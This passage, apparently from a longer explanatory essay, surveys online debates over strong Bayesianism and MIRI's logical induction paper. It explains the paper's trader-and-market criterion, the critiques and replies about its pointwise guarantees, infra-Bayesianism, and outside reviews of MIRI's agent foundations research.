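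The middle statements account for much of the increase. Without the second statement, the last one in the three-statement chain reaches only 89%. So a person's confidence that the US will exist in 2100 could depend on how many intermediate statements they happened to think of between that claim and the one about California.

The defender compared this to dealing with someone who selects the evidence. Suppose an adversary tosses a coin ten times and reveals only the heads. Anyone who takes the revealed tosses for a fair sample will conclude that the coin is biased. A sensible Bayesian gives selective reporting some probability from the start, and over time comes to favor that explanation. Similarly, a reasoner could allow for the possibility that somebody was showing them only the statements between A and Z and withholding others that would temper their confidence. The defender couldn't show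 this with a quick calculation, but was "pretty sure it's the only way".

In reply, nostalgebraist quoted Abram Demski's "All Mathematicians are Trollable", which is less about being fooled by others than about mathematicians misleading themselves through the order in which they look at proofs. He argued that even if logical facts arrive in a fair order, several in a row will sometimes push the same way by chance, and the reasoner will swing to an extreme. He knew of one method, the Eisenstat prior, that makes the order irrelevant by treating each logical fact as a fresh random sample instead of a clue to something fixed. But the consequences of a set of axioms *are* fixed, and mathematicians do take them as clues. Many came to doubt that P equals NP (roughly, that every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve) because so many ways for it to be true had failed. He also knew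 no way to use the Eisenstat prior in real decisions. He concluded that there was no standard Bayesian answer yet, only partial attempts.

nostalgebraist came out ahead here. The defender had shown that a Bayesian can update on a logical fact, which he had wrongly doubted. But the chain goes wrong because its statements start out independent, and a suspicion of hidden selection doesn't remove that mistake. A better prior would, and to build one a person would have to think through the logical relations first. That is the work they were supposed to be able to put off.

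### A law or a toolbox

The broader defence of Bayes was that it is a standard for reasoning, not a procedure. In an essay on toolbox thinking and law thinking, Yudkowsky imagined two characters. Msr. Toolbox thinks different statistical methods suit different problems, and only someone naive would use one for everything. Msr. Lawful answers that Bayes describes the best possible update even where nobody can compute it, just as the Carnot cycle describes an ideal heat engine that nobody can build. Toolbox keeps hearing this as an instruction to do Bayesian calculations all the time.

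Lawful's confidence comes from theorems about what goes wrong for people who break the rules of probability. The simplest involve bets. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and win £1, so they lose 20p whatever the weather.

tristanm had defended the idea of a single standard in June 2017, on the ground that a toolbox of methods gives up on converging on objective truth. ChristianKl compared this to believing in God because life would be meaningless otherwise. TheAncientGeek pointed out that people can choose different tools simply to save effort, and that this implies nothing about whether there is one truth to find. A better defence came from ksvanhorn, who cited Cox's theorem: anyone who wants to extend true-or-false logic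 to degrees of certainty, and who accepts a few requirements about consistency, ends up with the ordinary rules of probability. But cousin_it, who agreed that correct reasoning probably has simple principles, thought that Bayes was itself only an approximation to them, as Newton's mechanics is to later physics. Full Bayesianism required logical omniscience, and real reasoners needed a theory that did without it.

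nostalgebraist told the 2018 commenters that Yudkowsky's essay didn't answer him. The law applies to a problem only once somebody has written it down as a complete hypothesis space, and for most practical problems nobody can. Then there is often no fact about whether a person has followed the law. He compared the defence to citing a theorem about what one could do with a magical oracle when there is no oracle. "Solve a different problem so you can use my theorem", he wrote, is no solution to the original problem.

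He also denied that Bayes was simply the better method for anyone with enough time and computing power. Getting knowledge into the required form takes both, and whether to use them this way is itself a decision with tradeoffs. This counts against the Carnot comparison. An engineer can measure how far a real engine falls short of the ideal, because heat and work are well defined for both, but a person who can't state their problem in Bayesian form has no ideal answer to compare theirs with.

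One commenter replied that a theorem about an oracle can be true and useful without being a recipe. nostalgebraist agreed but called this faint praise, since p-adic analysis, an abstract branch of number theory, might turn out to be useful too. The commenter guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50–80% of nontrivial problems of knowledge. One of their examples was that people shouldn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. They can think a small drop likely, but only if a small chance of a large rise balances it. Someone who expects next month's news to leave them more pessimistic on average should be more pessimistic now. People can apply this test without a hypothesis space if they are a little honest with themselves, and it is probably the best case anyone made for Bayes as a law.

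By this point the two mostly agreed. The commenter accepted that logical omniscience was a real problem, that Bayesianism was not a complete theory of knowledge, and that both Jaynes and Yudkowsky had sometimes overreached, but still called strong Bayesianism a straw man. Another commenter had never met anyone who wanted to apply Bayesian probability literally to every modelling problem. But nostalgebraist had defined strong Bayesianism as a view about why good reasoning works, and Yudkowsky's argument about ignorant minds is very close to that view. Others held it too. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that the Way of Bayes "shows the underlying structure of reality" that makes various ways of reasoning mistaken, and insisted that this was not a joke.

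### Later critics and repairs

That remark came in response to Richard Ngo, who adopted nostalgebraist's definition in *Against strong bayesianism*. Ngo argued that the Bayesian ideal was a poor guide to thinking about people or advanced AI, though he did not criticize Bayesian statistics. His main example was Blockhead, an imaginary machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It would seem intelligent without thinking. Ngo saw the same danger in mathematical ideals that match good reasoning only with infinite computing power. Such an ideal may reach the right answers by a completely different kind of operation, and researchers may study it mainly because they can prove theorems about it.

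In the comments on the post, originally titled *Against bayesianism*, Ngo said he was aiming partly at AI safety researchers who used models of near-ideal reasoning, but that he didn't have time for a thorough critique. A defender repeated the comparison to a Carnot engine, with Solomonoff induction as the ideal. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, but the defender expected any good AI design to approach it as computing power grew, and any good designer to know about it. Ngo's complaint could still hold even if the defender was right, since how a system behaves as computing power grows without limit may reveal little about how well it works with the power it has.

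Commenters differed on how useful Bayesian thinking had been in their own work. One credited it with five of the seven biggest successes of their career. In a large company's spelling and grammar checker, this commenter recognised a buried calculation that combined a prior with evidence, and noticed that two exponents in it differed for no good reason. The engineers had fitted them to the data, and the fit looked good only because some of the test data had slipped into the training data. Any statistician would have called that a mistake, but this commenter knew where to look because they knew Bayes' rule. Another commenter, a data journalist for ten years, had very rarely found explicit Bayesian calculation useful for working out what was true. This commenter also quoted a paper by Gelman and Shalizi, who argue that the most successful Bayesian statistics doesn't support Bayesian philosophy,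 because good practitioners also check whether their model fits the data and replace it if it doesn't, a step that falls outside Bayesian updating.

Some researchers tried to repair the theory instead. MIRI's logical induction was an attempt to do without logical omniscience, and nostalgebraist took its existence as proof that the problem was real, though he didn't think it solved his version. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced on LessWrong in 2020, addresses another of his worries, that the truth may lie outside the hypothesis space. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each action by its worst average result across the set.

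Suppose the reasoner knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 70%. A bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails is worth at least £1 on average, so the reasoner accepts it. The reasoner refuses an even £10 bet on heads, which could lose £2 on average, and an even £10 bet on tails, which could lose £4. An ordinary Bayesian would have to settle on one number for the chance of heads, and would then take one side of the even bet unless that number was exactly 50%.

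A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can list every possibility. By 2025 Kosoy and a co-author were proving limits on how much a reasoner using such hypotheses loses by having to learn which of them is right. The reasoner still needs a source for its hypotheses, and always preparing for the worst can make it turn down good bets.

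## What did MIRI's logical induction paper show?

An advanced AI would have to reason about other computer programs, and about its own beliefs and future decisions, without time to run every calculation. Agent foundations research therefore needed an account of good reasoning for a mind that hasn't worked out everything its beliefs imply. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues expected engineers to rely on shortcuts, but thought the resulting systems would be easier to make reliable if engineers could relate those shortcuts to an ideal method that provably behaves well. Ordinary probability theory couldn't supply that ideal because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

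One of their examples is a computer whose output you don't know. You might not know it because you didn't see the coin toss that decided the computer's input. Or you might know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the answer, which depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. A logically omniscient reasoner could have the first kind of doubt, which you settle by looking, but not the second, which you settle by thinking.

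In the paper's setup, a slow process publishes theorems day by day, like mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner assigns probabilities to statements that haven't been proved yet, and should favour the provable ones well before their proofs arrive. MIRI's announcement gave the example of programmers guessing whether a piece of software has a bug.

### Beliefs as share prices

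Each statement has shares that pay $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability is the price, so a reasoner who gives a statement 50% has to buy or sell its shares at 50 cents that day. The reasoner deals with traders, which are computer programs that can use every price to date to place their orders. Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning that their running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

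Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is certain to pay $1, so by day 100 the trader is $50 ahead and still gaining. This trader exploits the reasoner. More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of marking statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

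A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "A or B" has a proof, neither A nor B has one, and shares in A and B are priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10. To stop losing money this way, the reasoner has to raise the two prices until they add up to at least $1.

The criterion in "Logical Induction" is a looser version of the betting argument for ordinary probability. Under the older argument, people are irrational if they would lose to some bookmaker, even one who merely knows more mathematics. "Logical Induction" considers only bookmakers with limited computing time and allows limited losses.

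It follows that every price eventually settles down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns before they are proved. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running it on input *n* might take until long after day *n*, but a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain by day *n* that the output will be one of the three. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7.

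Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow from those two. No algorithm could have all 17, because some conflict.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader, and on day *n* it considers only the first *n*. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and scales down any order that could push a copy's losses past its budget. Then it adds the orders into one supertrader, weighting the copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 1/2^(*k*+*b*).

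Next it searches for prices that limit the supertrader's gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half the previous day's limit on each day after that. The supertrader's total gain therefore never reaches $1.

Such prices exist because traders may not change their orders abruptly as prices change. Without that rule, a trader could exploit a statement that is true only if its own price today is below 50 cents. The trader could buy it at any price under 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would stop the trading. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

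Suppose some trader on the list could make unlimited profits. The supertrader would get a fixed fraction of those profits, while all the other copies can cost it no more than $2. Its own profit would then be unlimited too, but the algorithm keeps that profit below $1. So no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

The same arithmetic limits each trader's gain. Trader 3 with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/16. Subtracting $2 from a sixteenth of its gain must leave less than $1, so it always gains less than $48. For trader 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

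The paper called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one conjecture. Its inventors compared it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but whose basic idea of weighing the advice of many experts resembles methods that work well in practice.

### nostalgebraist's objection

nostalgebraist posted his critique on Tumblr. Tarn Somervell Fletcher linked to it on MIRI's research forum, because nostalgebraist was wary of logging in there through Facebook. He did log in later, and the forum's software labelled him IAFF User 240.

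He accepted the theorems. His main complaint was that the criterion was too weak, rather than that the algorithm was slow. The criterion rules out a trader profiting forever, but it doesn't limit how long the reasoner can take to correct the mistake that the trader is profiting from. The paper proves that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so a reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first billion days and still qualify.

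As a result, the paper's guarantees hold pointwise and not uniformly. Each good property holds from some day onwards, but the day can differ from one property to the next. Uniform convergence would mean that a single day works for all of them. Suppose one property starts to hold on day 10, the next on day 100, the next on day 1,000, and so on. Every property holds eventually, but on any given day infinitely many don't hold yet. For a logical inductor, the dates are also unknown. If the list of traders is in an arbitrary order, the trader that would enforce the property you care about may not have been reached yet.

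He imagined someone changing the algorithm so that it stopped adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. This would void the guarantees, since they depend on the list including every efficient trader. But it wouldn't change any output he would see in his lifetime, so the guarantees can't explain anything the algorithm does well in that time.

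He also compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. For example, *x*² − 2 is zero at the square root of 2, about 1.414214. Newton's method replaces each guess *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is right to within about two millionths. The other method goes through all the rational numbers in some arbitrary order and keeps the best one so far. It eventually gets as close as you like, but if the order begins with the whole numbers from 1 to a million, the best guess after a million steps is still 1. Nostalgebraist said that this second method was "just trolling you", and he thought the paper's way of adding traders to the list had the same fault.

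### The replies

Vanessa Kosoy, who had her own paper on a generalisation of logical induction, gave the longest reply. She didn't think it was useful to complain that the results were only asymptotic, or about the very long run, because that is true of half of theoretical computer science. She read the paper as an existence proof, and compared it to the theoretical result that a neural network that fits enough data as well as possible will predict new data well. Finding the best fit is intractable in general, so engineers use gradient descent, which improves the network in small steps, and nobody knew why it worked so well. She expected that there would be efficient algorithms similar to logical induction too.

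nostalgebraist replied that he wasn't doubting whether anyone could reach the goal. He was doubting whether the goal was worth much, and an existence proof doesn't help with that. Kosoy conceded that the property was too weak by itself, but called it a necessary step towards stronger ones. She also thought the root-finding comparison unfair, since it is trivial to show that a search through the rationals converges, and it was hard to show that a logical inductor exists. That is a good reason to admire the proof. It has no bearing on whether the criterion picks out methods that work in a reasonable time.

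She next suggested ordering the traders by simplicity, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Useful patterns would then tend to come early. nostalgebraist said he would be interested in the results, but thought any success would come from the ordering and not from the criterion, which a terrible ordering satisfies just as well.

They then argued about a statistical method for fitting a curve to noisy data, which accepts a more complicated curve only if it improves the fit enough. Kosoy said that the preference for simple curves comes from outside the mathematics, from an expectation that real curves are fairly smooth. nostalgebraist, in another comment as IAFF User 240, pointed out that the formula for the error the method tries to reduce includes a measure of complexity. So the theory itself gives a reason to start with simple curves. Nobody in the thread had a comparable formula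 for logical induction, where favoring simplicity remained a sensible guess.

Another commenter agreed that the guarantees were pointwise, but argued that no stronger guarantee was possible. If three digits of π are so far out that no efficient method can predict them, the reasoner can do no better than price each of the 1,000 possibilities at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. But the traders include every efficient program, so one of them has the right answer already written into it and multiplies its stake a thousandfold. Longer runs of digits allow even bigger wins, so there is no day after which the reasoner is safe from every trader at once. The commenter added that one trader can enforce many patterns together, so doing well against a few traders is already quite an achievement.

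One can limit each trader's total winnings in proportion to its starting wealth. Kosoy gave nostalgebraist the best reply he got, offering a similar bound from her own paper, and he thanked her and said he would think about it. Suppose a trader with $1 doubles its money whenever it catches a mistake. Under the $48 limit, trader 3 can do this at most five times. Trader 100 can do it only 102 times, which is much less alarming than a limit of 10³⁰ dollars.

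But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. A trader can't safely bet its winnings again until the proofs come in, which may take arbitrarily long, and it can't punish further mistakes in the meantime. The bound also applies only to this particular algorithm. As nostalgebraist pointed out, another reasoner could lose any amount to trader 3 in its first billion days and still meet the criterion.

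He thought the impossibility argument counted against the framework. MIRI had invented the notions of trader and exploitation for this paper, so they were as open to criticism as anything else in it. If they allowed only a weak guarantee and ruled out the obvious stronger one, he thought MIRI was probably looking at the problem at the wrong "resolution".

Alex Mennen was more worried than Kosoy, for a reason the paper also proves. Suppose a computer program could tell you how long to wait until any given price was within 10 cents of its final value. Provable statements end at $1 and disprovable ones at $0, so you could wait, look at the price, and put each statement in one of two groups, one containing everything provable and the other everything disprovable. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for all of arithmetic, so no program can compute the waiting time either, however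 much anyone improves the algorithm. Mennen granted that the paper also proves subtler virtues, which appear before prices reach their final values, but it proves only that they appear "eventually", without giving a time.

Kosoy answered that she cared more about forecasting than about formal logic, and someone objected that the problem was even worse in forecasting. Mennen's argument is a partial defense of the paper, since an algorithm can't be faulted for lacking something no algorithm could have. But it also makes it harder to share Kosoy's hope that practical methods will follow, as they did with neural networks. Engineers can at least test a neural network on new data and see that it works.

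By the end, the participants disputed hardly any of the mathematics. Kosoy and nostalgebraist agreed that the criterion needed an addition, and that the idea of combining traders might one day lead to useful methods. The commenter who had defended pointwise guarantees doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, partly because finding the right prices is so hard. They still disagreed about whether the criterion was a foundation for the stronger theory or a distraction from it. nostalgebraist allowed that it might serve as a sanity check, but worried that it might rule out the wrong failures, including some that a fast and useful method could not avoid.

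A later discovery makes that worry more plausible. A reasoner who began with the final, perfected probabilities and never changed them would fail the criterion. Suppose it priced each of an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the axioms leave open at 50 cents. A trader could stake $1 on the first answer being yes, then everything it would win on the second being yes, and so on. The trader can lose only $1, but no proof ever rules out that all the answers are yes, in which case its holdings double with every bet. A logical inductor has to keep changing its prices in response to bets like these, even on questions that no proof will ever settle. One researcher found the result puzzling but not damning, and had unpublished work on a looser criterion that a reasoner with fixed probabilities would pass.

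### Outside reviewers

The foundation Open Philanthropy asked outsiders and its own advisers to judge MIRI's mathematics. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers work that came before logical induction. One of the papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about how a formal logical system can reason about itself.

An internal reviewer thought MIRI believed that robust reasoning would resemble logical proof so closely that obstacles to one would be obstacles to the other. According to a written reply, which Open Philanthropy also published, this didn't quite capture MIRI's view. The reviewer also did not count one of the paper's ideas as a contribution, because it was older and had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. According to the reply, the idea had passed peer review for a 2014 conference, which suggests that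 even sympathetic readers still had trouble keeping track of what MIRI had published.

Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research but gave it $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom it rated highly had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who led its work on AI safety, was more doubtful in a write-up that year. He thought the core of agent foundations was unlikely to apply to the advanced AI that people would build, and noticed that few AI researchers championed it. He saw more promise in training AI to reason by learning from people. Like nostalgebraist, he accepted that the mathematics was sound but questioned what anyone could do with it.

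### After the paper

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented the same criterion more briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They still claimed some of its benefits only for a reasoner with "enough time to think".

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun other lines of research alongside agent foundations and would keep most new results private by default, so outsiders could no longer judge much of its work by reading it. At the end of 2020 it reported that the newer research had largely failed. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, after deciding that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time.

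Logical induction still has admirers elsewhere. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics, and explains why its market doesn't just pay out when a proof appears. If it did, prices would measure only whether a statement is provable, and when neither a statement nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless. Logical induction also values shares by the ways the statements could still be true or false together, so both prices can be above zero and add up to $1.
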